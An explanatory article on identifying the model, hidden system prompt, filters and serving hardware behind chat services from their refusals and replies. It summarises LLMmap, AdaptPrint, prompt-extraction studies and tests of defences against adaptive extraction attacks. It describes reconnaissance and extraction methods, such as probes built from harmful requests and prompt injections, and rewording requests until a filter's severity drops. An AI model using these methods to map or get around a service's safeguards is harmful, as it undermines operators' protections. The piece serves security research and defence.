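# Fingerprinting a chat model from its refusals: what attackers can learn and whether uniform refusals prevent it

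## What does a refusal reveal?

A refusal is a reply in which a chat service declines a request. The large language models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests because their developers trained them to, and companies that build chatbots on these models usually add their own rules. Fingerprinting means using observable behaviour to identify which model, or which part of a service, is in use. Refusals are useful for this because models and filters differ in what they decline and how they word it, and anyone with access to the chat window can collect examples. This matters mostly for security, since someone trying to get past a safeguard would first want to know what it is.

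### The parts of a chat service

A typical service has four parts. An input filter checks the user's message. The system prompt, which users normally do not see, gives the model the operator's instructions before the conversation. The model writes a reply, and an output filter checks it. Both filters are safety filters, which are separate programs or models that can block requests or replies. Papers often call them guardrails.

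*Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes services in which the input filter, the model and the output filter can each refuse. An outsider who gets a refusal does not know at first which one produced it.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a filtering product that any company can rent from Amazon's cloud business. The product checks the user's message against all of the operator's policies in parallel. If a policy blocks the message, the user gets a text that the operator wrote in advance, and the product discards whatever the model produced. If the message passes, the product checks the model's answer too. If the answer violates a policy, the product either replaces it with the prepared text or masks the sensitive parts. So the user can get a refusal even when the model has written a complete answer.

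The system prompt can change what the model declines, but it cannot block anything itself because it is only text that the model reads. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, models should follow user and developer instructions except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion" (a reply that helps only as far as is safe). A bank can therefore write "do not discuss investments" into its system prompt, and a model that would explain index funds elsewhere will decline to do so on the bank's website.

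### What comes back with a "no"

The simplest signal is whether the service answered. A user who changes the request slightly and tries again learns something about the boundary between requests the service answers and those it refuses.

Refusals also differ in their wording. A uniform refusal uses the same fixed wording every time, while a model that composes its own refusals varies them and falls into habits of phrasing. Whether a refusal gives a reason is a separate matter. An opaque refusal gives none, and an explanatory refusal tells the user what was wrong with the request or how to change it. A uniform refusal can still give a reason, as "We cannot discuss investments" does, though people tend to treat "uniform" and "opaque" as the same thing. A model can also word every refusal differently without ever giving a reason.

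Side information is everything a service returns along with the text. Developers who connect their own programs to a model see the most of it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt returns an HTTP 400 error, the standard code for a bad request. A blocked reply returns code 200, which normally means success, and a field that lists "content_filter" as the reason the text stopped. A developer can therefore tell from the code alone whether the filter blocked the prompt or the reply. When the service streams its reply piece by piece, the user may also see the beginning before the filter cuts it off.

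Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three formats for refusals. If a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) stops the reply, the developer gets a successful response marked as a refusal, with a policy category such as "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation. A request that fails the input checks gets a 400 error. A refusal the model writes itself looks like any other text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* adds that a developer can usually get an answer to a refused request by sending it to another Claude model, which implies that Claude models differ in which requests they refuse.

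The bank's software receives these codes and can hide them from customers by showing any message the bank chooses. Delay is harder to hide. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), GPT-4o used as a filter took 0.97 seconds on average in one set of tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash took 0.42 seconds in another. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) says that real-time use requires a delay under 100 milliseconds, that filters built on language models are slow, and that cloud-based filters add further delay. Both papers treat delay as a drawback for users. These figures don't establish whether an outsider could use delay to tell filters apart over an ordinary internet connection to a busy server.

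### A bank's chatbot refuses twice

An invented case, based on an example in AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, shows how these signals combine. The example is a banking application that blocks requests for illegal investment advice. Bedrock Guardrails lets an operator list denied topics, list exact words to block (such as competitors' names) and write the message that users get.

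Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether to move some savings into shares. It replies almost at once, "Sorry, I can't help with this request. Please contact your branch." The customer then asks about a particular fund and gets exactly the same reply. These replies suggest a filter that blocks the topic and returns a prepared message, and they reveal almost nothing about the model behind it.

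Now suppose the reply had been "I can't recommend specific investments, but I can explain how our fixed-term and instant-access accounts differ." On a second try, the wording changes and includes details from the question. The model probably wrote this refusal. Since the model would ordinarily discuss shares, the refusal may also reflect an instruction in the system prompt, perhaps one to steer customers towards the bank's own accounts.

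Neither inference is reliable. An operator can instruct a model to decline in one fixed sentence, in which case the first reply would come from the model. An outsider who cares about the difference will send probes, which are requests made to learn about the service rather than to get an answer.

What probes can uncover falls under three headings:

- the model, through its habits of phrasing and its particular pattern of refusals;
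- the hidden instructions, through topics that the chatbot declines although the model would normally answer;
- the filters, through prepared messages, error codes and harmless requests that a filter blocks by mistake.

### Reconnaissance before chat models

Reconnaissance is the information-gathering stage of an attack. A classic example is finding out which operating system a remote computer runs. Fyodor (1998), in *Remote OS detection via TCP/IP Stack FingerPrinting*, explained that this is useful mainly because many security holes exist only in particular versions. Sometimes an attacker gets only one try, because a failed attempt crashes the target program. An attacker who has already catalogued half a million machines can also wait for news of a hole and look up which of them have it.

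The easy method is to read the banner, a line of text in which many servers name their operating system. Fyodor thought little of this method because administrators can turn the banner off or replace it with a false one. The better method was to send odd packets (small units of network data) and study the replies. One such packet signals the end of a connection that was never opened. The internet standard calls for no response, but Windows and several other systems of the time sent one anyway, so any reply narrowed the possibilities. Another clue was the "window size", a number in the reply that governs how much data the other side may send. IBM's AIX used a value that Fyodor had seen in no other system. Nmap, the scanner that came out of this work, now sends up to 16 probes and combines dozens of attributes of the responses into one fingerprint.

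The method has limits that also matter for chat services. Fyodor's version could not distinguish Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows NT, apparently because they shared their networking code. A firewall can also drop a probe, so the attacker gets no reply from the machine, much as an input filter's fixed message replaces whatever the model would have written. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) applied the approach to language models, with refusals of harmful requests serving as the equivalent of replies to malformed packets.

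### How error messages gave away encrypted text

In 2002, Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* that error messages can let an attacker read encrypted data without the key. This is much more damaging than fingerprinting an operating system, which only identifies the target.

Many encryption schemes work on blocks of a fixed size, say eight bytes, so the sender must pad the last block if it is short. If three bytes are missing, the sender adds three bytes that each hold the number 3. The receiver decrypts the message, checks that the padding has this form, and returns an error if it does not.

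In CBC, the encryption mode that Vaudenay studied, changing one byte of an encrypted block changes the matching byte of the next block after decryption, in a way an attacker can calculate. An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message sends altered copies until one draws no padding error. That copy most likely decrypts to a block that ends in 1, the shortest valid padding, and simple arithmetic then gives the original byte. Each reply reveals only one bit of information, whether the padding was valid. A byte has 256 possible values, so the search takes 128 tries on average, and recovering a block of eight bytes takes 8 × 128 = 1,024.

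The attacker must be able to tell a padding error from other errors. TLS 1.0, a protocol for secure internet connections, had one error code for bad padding and another for a message that failed its integrity check (a test of whether someone had tampered with it). *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues) explains that TLS was still hard to attack this way because it encrypted its error messages and ended the session after an error. WTLS, a related protocol for mobile phones, sent the padding error unencrypted and seldom ended the session, so the attack worked there.

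Developers of TLS software responded by giving both errors the same message. A year after Vaudenay's paper, Canvel and colleagues showed that the errors could still be told apart by timing the replies. The server ran an integrity check only if the padding was good, so those replies took longer. On a local network, the average times were about 21.6 milliseconds for bad padding and 23.6 for good. An attacker close to the server could recover an email password in less than an hour by repeating the measurement over many sessions. Sending no reply may not have helped either. Vaudenay had pointed out that in IPSEC, another security protocol, the receiver discards a badly padded message, and that the lack of any reaction could itself reveal that the padding was bad.

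A padding check gives the same verdict on the same input every time, and each verdict rules something out. A chat model, however, chooses its words partly at random, and there is no formula for working out a system prompt from a collection of refusals. The padding attack is a good reason to take small signals seriously, but we can't use it to estimate how quickly they add up against a chatbot.

### Honest users and attackers get the same reply

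Research on chat models often discusses two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it is meant to refuse. A prompt injection is text someone plants in a model's input, such as in a web page the model will read, to try to replace the operator's or user's instructions.

Refusals help such attackers only if the attack is adaptive, meaning that each attempt depends on the replies to earlier ones, as in Vaudenay's attack. Someone who works through a fixed list of prompts gains nothing from an informative refusal, so a defence that does well against the list may do badly against a person who reads the replies.

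Researchers usually score attacks by attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves under the study's success test. Rates from different studies are often not comparable. An attacker with five tries per goal will generally achieve more goals than an attacker with one, and a test that accepts any compliant-sounding answer will count more successes than a test that checks whether the answer would work.

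People who meant no harm can also receive false refusals, which are refusals of requests that the service should have answered. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* traces many of these to filters that reject harmless text because it superficially resembles harmful text. dw-eastwind (2026) described what looks like a typical case in *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum. The developer was building a system to quote prices for industrial safety equipment, and the filter blocked a user's search for a detection tube that measures low concentrations of gas in workplaces. The error response listed every category as safe except one related to physical harm, which it marked as medium severity. From this the developer inferred that a chemical's name in the product name had probably triggered the filter, and asked how to adjust the filter.

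Without those details, the developer would have had little information to work with. But an attacker who got the same response would know which category had blocked the request and at what severity, and could reword the request and check whether the severity fell. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict for AI agents: a fixed refusal leaves honest users unable to recover, but an explanation can show an attacker what to try next.

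The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Say a customer asks how much tax is due on savings interest, mentions in passing that the money came from selling a fund, and gets the stock refusal. A reply such as "I can't discuss investment funds, but you can ask me about your savings account" would probably help the customer get an answer on the next try. But anyone testing the filter would also learn from it that the word "fund" had triggered the refusal.

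## Can the underlying model be identified from its replies?

An outsider can often identify the underlying model from its replies. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, a tool that sends eight messages to a chat application and uses the replies to identify the model behind it. It chose correctly among 42 models from 2024 about 95% of the time. Accuracy is lower in newer tests with longer system prompts. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) reports 81% for its own method with 27 possible models, and much less for LLMmap. Refusals are useful evidence, but an outsider can also identify a model from ordinary answers.

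### What makes a probe useful

Pasquini and colleagues assume an outsider who can only send messages and read replies. Each reply depends on the model but also on things the outsider can't see, such as the system prompt and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The application may also look up documents and add them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation) or tell the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The outsider wants to identify the exact version of the model with as few messages as possible.

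A good probe draws different replies from different models, but similar replies from the same model under different system prompts and settings. A simple multiplication is a poor probe because nearly every model gives the same answer. A request for a poem is also poor, because the same model writes a new poem each time.

Both properties have a formula. Write M(q) for the reply of model M to probe q, and d for a measure of how far apart two replies are. The first property calls for a probe that makes this average as large as possible, taken over pairs of models M and M′:

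E[ d( M(q), M′(q) ) ]

The second calls for a probe that makes the following average as small as possible. Here s and s′ are two different set-ups, each a combination of system prompt, sampling settings and prompting method:

E[ d( s(M(q)), s′(M(q)) ) ]

The team chose the probes by greedy search rather than calculating them from the formulas, which define the goal. They collected about 50 candidates, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. The search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the probe that raises the tool's accuracy most. Accuracy levelled off at eight probes. A probe that reveals little by itself can still be added, because it may separate two models that the other probes don't distinguish.

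### Five kinds of probe

The candidates came from five families:

- questions about the model's own training, which models often answer with invented details that differ from one model to the next;
- questions about the model's name or maker;
- requests for harmful help, which most models refuse;
- questions on contested public matters, where safety training tends to produce a settled answer;
- malformed messages, such as a mixture of languages or a string of nonsense.

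The final eight probes include one request for harmful help, one that mixes languages, and two from each of the other families. Three of the eight also contain a prompt injection.

Pasquini and colleagues treat refusals as error messages whose wording can help identify the model. Each developer trains its own models to refuse, so the wording varies between models and sometimes between versions. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, tended to restate the harmful task while declining it, and GPT-4o did not. Refusals also stay consistent across system prompts, unless the operator dictates their wording. A bank's system prompt changes how the model talks about savings but has little effect on whether it will explain how to build a weapon. Adding a prompt injection to a question about the model's maker raised identification accuracy by 4%, but adding one to harmful requests helped little because the replies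 were already consistent.

Asking a model for its name, like reading a server's banner, is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini and colleagues found that only a few of the models they tested could name themselves, and most of those gave just the family name. One, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. They also list 14 models that gave a wrong name or maker, usually because developers had trained them on text from other companies' models, typically OpenAI's. For example, a model called SOLAR answered that it was GPT-3. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

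Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, tested how well a model can be identified by asking it questions. One language model wrote the questions, and another scored the answers and suggested better questions. This method identified the right model out of 14 candidates 31.6% of the time.

A wrong answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi", so asking a model what it is separates these two related models, which might otherwise look alike.

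### From eight replies to one model

Since a model's replies vary, Pasquini and colleagues trained a classifier to find what they have in common. It works in four steps:

1. An off-the-shelf embedding model converts each probe and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A trained layer joins the two lists for each exchange and compresses them to 384 numbers.
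3. A small transformer, the type of network that language models also use, takes in all eight exchanges together with one extra list that serves as a blank summary. It compares the exchanges with one another and ignores their order.
4. The summary comes out filled in, and the classifier uses it to identify the model.

The trainable part has about 8 million parameters and takes up about 30 megabytes, so it runs on an ordinary computer. Because the classifier takes both the probe and the reply as input, an attacker can reword a probe without retraining it from scratch.

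The last step has two versions. In the closed-set version, one more layer turns the summary into a score for each of the 42 models. The prediction is the model with the highest score, so it is always one from the training set.

In the open-set version, the summary is the fingerprint. The classifier trains on pairs of fingerprints and learns to place them close together if they come from the same model under different set-ups, and far apart if they come from different models. To identify a service, the user computes its fingerprint and looks for the closest one in a database. Closeness means cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two fingerprints when their lists of numbers are treated as arrows. Anyone can add a new model to the database without retraining the classifier, which is useful because new models appear every few weeks.

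### Results on 2024 models

The 42 versions included three models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The rest were open models, which anyone can download. For each version, the team simulated 75 applications with different system prompts, sampling settings and prompting methods. They then tested the classifier on applications whose system prompts, templates and sampling settings had not appeared in training, except that both sets included temperature zero (no randomness). The classifier therefore couldn't succeed by memorising how a model sounds under a particular system prompt.

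In the closed-set version, three probes gave about 90% accuracy and all eight gave 95.3%, compared with 2.4% for random guessing. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. Most of the errors for that model were confusions with close relatives such as Smaug, which another company made by training the same model further.

The open-set version reached 91% accuracy on models it was trained on. The more realistic test uses models that the classifier has never seen but whose fingerprints are in the database. The team tested this by removing each of the 42 models from training in turn, and accuracy averaged 81%. It was 82% on ten further models that were used neither in training nor in choosing the probes. Having an earlier model from the same family in the training set made no real difference. Having a related model in the database may even reduce accuracy, since most mistakes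 on these models were mix-ups within a family.

If the database has no fingerprint for the model, the nearest match will be wrong. An additional check for such cases was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The team ran every application it probed, including in a demonstration that used LLMmap as the first stage of a prompt injection attack. The figures therefore describe services that answer every probe and use one model throughout.

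### Newer models and longer system prompts

A real service may not answer every probe. Li and colleagues ran LLMmap's eight probes through three commercial-style input filters. The prompt-injection filter rejected three probes, and the jailbreak filter rejected four. The third filter, which checked whether a message fitted the service's purpose, rejected 133 of 144 probes across 18 system prompts. A bank with such a filter would return its stock refusal to nearly all of LLMmap's probes.

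AdaptPrint avoids this by asking harmless questions on the service's own topic. A helper model writes a question that calls for some reasoning but leads to one main line of explanation. For the bank, it might ask how someone should choose between two savings accounts if they will need part of the money within a year. The method then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways:

- **Direct:** each candidate answers the same question.
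- **Continuation:** each candidate gets the first part of the service's reply and continues it, and the method compares the result with what the service actually wrote.
- **Follow-up:** the helper model writes a second question based on the first reply. The service and all the candidates answer it with the earlier exchange in view.

The continuation and follow-up comparisons are based on the idea that a model should be best at continuing its own text. Li and colleagues tested this on four small open models, and each generally assigned a higher probability to its own replies than the other three did. A long passage of the service's text also partly makes up for the system prompt being hidden, because it gives the candidate models an example of how the service answers.

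The score for each comparison gives equal weight to similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, and overlap in short runs of words. The method picks the candidate with the highest total score. Each starting question takes two messages to the service, so three questions take six.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts and tried to identify them from among 27 candidates. A single starting question identified the right model 56% to 66% of the time, depending on the question, and three questions together reached 80.6%. The right model was among the top three candidates 90.3% of the time. None of the three comparisons exceeded 68% when used alone. Querying all the candidates cost about four cents per service.

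LLMmap did much worse in these tests than in its original evaluation. Bhardwaj and Mishra had also got a lower score when they retrained it on 14 models and tested it with ten exchanges per application.

| Test of LLMmap | Models to choose from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, closed set | 42 | 95% |
| Pasquini and colleagues, open set, model left out of training | 42 | 81% |
| Bhardwaj and Mishra, retrained | 14 | 74% |
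| Li and colleagues, reference fingerprints from many system prompts | 12 | 57% |
| Li and colleagues, reference fingerprints from one general system prompt | 27 | 37% |

Accuracy fell even though LLMmap had fewer models to choose from in the later studies, so something else made their tests harder. Bhardwaj and Mishra trained the tool on replies with little randomness and tested it on replies with more. Many of Li and colleagues' system prompts came from public collections of real ones and were several times as long as those they borrowed from LLMmap. Li and colleagues also matched services against stored fingerprints, so their result is more fairly compared with the 81% in the table. Both studies may understate LLMmap's accuracy, because researchers proposing a new method have little reason to optimize the old one. Still, the 95% is best read as a result for short system prompts and models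 the classifier was trained on.

AdaptPrint often failed on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose long answers lowered the score for word overlap. A different measure of overlap solved most of those cases but cut accuracy to 32% when applied to every model. When the right model might be missing from the list, the method can return no match unless the top candidate leads by a clear margin. Requiring a wider margin prevents more false matches but also discards more correct ones. None of the 27 candidates came from Anthropic, and those from OpenAI were mostly small or old, so the strongest models of late 2026 remain untested. The method also assumes that one model answers throughout, but some services send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The only public service in the study was a Python tutor on the chatbot site Poe, openly listed as using GPT-4o mini, which AdaptPrint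 correctly identified after two messages.

### Identification without choosing the questions

Bhardwaj and Mishra also considered an outsider who can't send probes and sees only replies to other people's questions. They collected answers from 14 models to 5,000 everyday prompts and trained a text classifier to tell the models apart. Its accuracy was 70.8% with a single reply and 79.4% with ten, slightly better than the retrained LLMmap. A weighted average of the two methods' predictions reached 86.5%, which suggests that the methods tend to make different mistakes.

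The bank's chat replies can reveal which model it uses, even if it blocks every suspicious message. A collection of screenshots from ordinary customers might be enough to identify the model.

### Software and hardware

An outsider who already knows the model can sometimes also identify the software and hardware that run it. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) did this using only the text of replies in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*. They examined three components: the inference engine (the program that manages requests to the model), the software that performs the model's attention calculations, and the type of graphics chip.

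The method works because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. In an example from Wimbauer and colleagues, a calculation whose exact result is 1 returned 0.99999994 on one Nvidia chip, the A100, and 0.99999905 on another, the H100. A language model does a huge number of such calculations per word, and the differences can build up. For one yes-or-no question, the same model gave "Yes" a probability of 38%, 50% or 56%, depending on the system it ran on. Usually the most likely word stays the same and the user sees no difference, but when two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the answer.

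The team therefore wrote prompts that lead to near-ties or strain one stage of the calculation. Some ask for a yes or no, some for an odd string or a number from a text, and some for many repetitions of a sentence. The team ran these prompts on 30 combinations of components with three small open models and trained a classifier on the answers.

With no randomness in the replies, the classifier identified the engine, chip and attention software every time, and for one model 113 prompts were enough. With randomness, average accuracy was 76% to 80% for the engine (guessing would give 25%), 58% to 78% for the chip (33%) and 46% to 71% for the attention software (17%). To reach that accuracy, the outsider has to repeat every prompt. Accuracy levelled off at 10 to 20 repeats, which can mean sending more than a thousand messages. If the service used a different level of randomness from the training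 data, accuracy for the engine dropped below 50%.

The method is useful to an attacker because popular engines such as vLLM and SGLang have had critical security holes. A customer could also use it to check whether a provider runs the chips it advertises. But the outsider must already know the model and system prompt, and must build a copy of every candidate system. Wimbauer and colleagues consider that infeasible for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run proprietary systems.

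### Refusal vectors require the model's weights

One kind of fingerprint depends entirely on refusal, yet an outsider can't use it. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, trace copied models by their "refusal vectors". They feed a model about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and record its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes each prompt. For each layer of the network they average the activations over the harmful prompts (h) and over the harmless ones (s), and take the direction from one average to the other:

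r = (h − s) / ‖h − s‖

The average of r over the middle layers, rescaled to length 1, is the fingerprint.

Independently trained models had fingerprints with a similarity close to zero. Xu and Sheng then tested 76 models made from six base models by further training, compression or merging, and matched every one to the right family. For two models whose safety training had been deliberately broken, the similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, still far above that of unrelated models.

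This is a tool for a model's owner or a regulator, and it requires the weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts model fingerprints by whether they use the weights, the internal activations or the behaviour. Someone with only a chat window can generally use only fingerprints based on behaviour. Xu and Sheng's 100% therefore doesn't show what such a person could learn from the refusals they receive.

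### Refusals or ordinary style?

Refusals carry information about the model that wrote them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reasons they gave and their phrasing. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0% to 4%. When the team collected refusals again from 13 of the models, using a partly different set of requests, the rate of each habit changed by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

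The same data suggest that refusals reveal a model's family or generation better than its exact version. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 differed by 2.4 points on average, less than the change between the two collections. The team did not try to identify models from their refusals, so it is unknown how well that would work.

Ordinary answers alone are clearly enough to identify the model. AdaptPrint uses only harmless questions, and Bhardwaj and Mishra trained their classifier on replies to everyday prompts. Pasquini and colleagues also replaced LLMmap's eight probes with random everyday tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or listing synonyms. LLMmap still reached about 90% accuracy with up to 30 of these tasks.

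It is harder to say how much refusals add. Pasquini and colleagues compared the fingerprint of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of five modified versions, and the closest was a version altered to stop it refusing. Only one of the eight probes asks for harmful help, so a change confined to refusals could not have moved the fingerprint very far, and the close match is weak evidence that refusals hardly matter. The same paper ranks harmful requests among the most effective probes, along with questions about the model's name. When the team tested countermeasures, they disguised the replies to both kinds of probe together, so their results don't isolate the effect of refusals.

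None of these studies compared a classifier trained on refusals with one trained on the same number of ordinary answers from the same models. The clearest advantage of refusals so far is that they may reduce the number of messages needed. LLMmap's first three probes, which include the harmful request, reach about 90% accuracy. An outsider who wants to avoid sending such a request, perhaps because it could get the account flagged, can get a similar result from a few dozen ordinary questions.

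## Can hidden instructions and safety filters be inferred too?

Outsiders can often infer both the hidden instructions and the safety filters, though they usually get the gist of the instructions rather than the exact text. Identifying the model helps because they can then ask that model the same questions without the bank's instructions and see which refusals are the bank's own. Many chatbots will also reveal their system prompt if asked in the right way.

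### What a system prompt contains

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort the contents of system prompts into five kinds: a role, formatting rules, tools the model can use, steps to follow, and safety rules. The prompts they studied ran from about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 4,000. A bank's prompt might tell the model to act as a polite savings adviser, keep answers short, look up balances with a particular program, check the customer's identity first, and refuse to discuss investments.

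Some prompts also contain information that doesn't belong there. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined leaked prompts from more than 1,000 chatbots and similar applications. Every prompt revealed how the application worked. About 5% included private documents, 2.9% gave the developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address, and 1.6% contained access secrets such as API keys, which work like passwords between programs. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to its map service. Another 0.8% contained the rules for defending the model against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

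### What refusals reveal about the instructions

An outsider can infer more about a hidden rule from a pattern of refusals than from one refused topic. If the bank's chatbot discusses savings, mortgages and tax but declines questions about funds, shares and bonds, an outsider can guess that the bank has ruled out investment advice. They can't tell from this pattern how the rule is worded, what exceptions it has, or whether the refusals come from a hidden instruction or a filter.

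The wording of a refusal can also reveal that hidden information exists. Suppose the bank lets its chatbot waive one overdraft fee a year for customers who complain, and tells it to keep this quiet. A customer asks whether the bank ever waives fees. "I cannot share that" suggests that a policy exists, while "I do not know" suggests that the chatbot has no information about one. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) raises this possibility for assistants with access to company documents, but does not measure it. The inference can easily be wrong, because a model that has learned to refuse all questions about internal policy will say "I cannot share that" even when there is no policy to hide.

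In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker against a model whose prompt contained secrets. They report that the attacker sometimes learned about a secret from changes in the model's refusals, even though the model never stated the secret. They don't say how often this happened or how much it revealed.

A model that refuses a direct request for its hidden instructions may still reveal them when asked another way. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing invented secrets and kept the 46 that all seven of their models refused to reveal when asked directly. When they asked for the same content in other ways, the most effective kinds of request succeeded more than 70% of the time.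 Several of the models were small or old, and successes included partial disclosures and paraphrases.

### Asking for the text itself

Chat services have leaked their system prompts since at least 2023. Deep and colleagues recount that a prompt injection that year got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its system prompt, including its codename, "Sydney".

Yang, Zeng and colleagues measured how common this is by testing 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They sent each request ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked, and the lowest rate on any platform was 81%. Where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the text was genuine. Otherwise, they required consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies, and two researchers had to agree that it was a leak. Consistency is weaker evidence than a developer's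 confirmation, since a model can invent similar text several times.

About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had told the model not to reveal its instructions. So this precaution often fails, but the figure doesn't show how often it works, because it excludes applications that didn't leak.

### How *Just Ask* counted its successes

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an even higher rate. Their automated agent recovered system prompts from all 41 commercial models it tried in January 2026, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But they counted a prompt as recovered if different attempts on the same model produced texts with similar meanings. They measured this similarity both when the agent repeated one approach and when it switched to another, and required the two scores to average at least 0.7. For most of the models, they had no true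 prompt to compare with.

The result depends heavily on that threshold. All 41 models pass at 0.70, but only 73% pass at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85. Most of the "recovered" prompts also contained little detail. Only 2% were word for word, 29% contained specific rules, and 68% amounted to a basic identity and generic guidelines.

In one example from the paper, a model gives two replies, each saying that a certain company made it and that it tries to be helpful, safe and honest. This counts as a successful extraction because the replies agree, but a model with no system prompt could say the same things because of its training. Eleven of the 41 models even named the wrong developer, which would be strange if they were repeating their own developer's instructions. The 100% is best read as the share of models that described themselves consistently.

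The evidence is better where the team could check the true text:

- Similarity was 0.89 for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose prompt its developer, xAI, has published.
- It was 0.94 for one component of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, whose prompt other people had extracted from the software.
- For two open-source coding tools it was 0.87 (Google's Gemini CLI) and 0.67 (OpenAI's Codex CLI).

The agent can therefore recover real instructions, but its accuracy varies. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between attempts correlated strongly (0.94) with similarity to the true prompt. That supports their measure for models that have a system prompt, but it can't show that all 41 models had one.

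The team tested defences on four models with known prompts, measuring how similar the recovered text was to the original. Average similarity was 0.719 with no defence. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it by 6.0%, to 0.676, and a longer defence that described known kinds of attack and how to respond lowered it by 18.4%, to 0.587. These percentages don't show how many prompts stayed secret. For Claude Opus 4.5, the plain instruction raised the score slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616.

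### Longer prompts and less visible output

Li, Lin and colleagues found that extraction gets harder as services grow more complex. They tested an existing method on GPT-4o with 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, and it did worse as the prompts became longer and more structured. The decline may not be due to length alone, because the fourth level also added defences. The method also did worse when the user saw only the final answer and not the model's reasoning or tool use, a restriction that many commercial services impose.

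The team could still extract parts of complex prompts. Their method recovered 31% of the key terms in the chatbot prompts, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. They also tested it on six agents that operate phones, websites or computers, where it recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms, depending on the agent. The earlier methods mostly recovered none.

The same paper shows why similarity scores can mislead. In one example, the true instruction tells an agent to open the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version telling the agent to *refuse* to do this scored higher on four common measures than a faithful summary in different words did.

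This may help explain a disagreement about plain "do not reveal" instructions. When Li, Lin and colleagues added one in a separate test, overall similarity for their method fell from 81% to 73%, a modest drop like the one in *Just Ask*. But the share of key terms recovered fell from 50% to 15%. A plain instruction may leave the gist exposed but protect much of the detail. A more determined attacker might recover some of that detail, since the team had not designed its method to get around defences.

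### Which defences hold up

Yang, Zeng and colleagues studied why secrecy instructions fail by examining models' attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. In successful attacks, attention shifted from the secrecy instruction towards the user's request early in the reply. Their remedy adds a short string of learned numbers after the instruction to draw attention back to it. It protected prompts about as well as the best existing defences and kept the applications more useful. However, learning these numbers requires access to the model's weights, so a bank that rents its model couldn't do this itself.

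In April 2026, Deep and colleagues compared nine set-ups under long, adaptive attack. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off. Its system prompt contained three secrets, such as a database access code, along with a persona name and five general instructions. A second copy of the model sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, basing each new round on the attacks that had come closest to succeeding.

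Each secret that appeared in a reply added 0.30 points to the attacker's score, the persona name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more words from the prompt added 0.05. A leak counted as serious if the score was at least 0.9, the total for all three secrets.

| Defence | Round of first serious leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Checks on the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
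| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Telling the model that the system prompt outranks the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |
| All of these defences together | none in 500 |
| All except the output filter | none in 500 |

Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped. Security rules at both ends of the prompt let through only a fragment in a 25-round test, so a short evaluation would have made that defence look safe.

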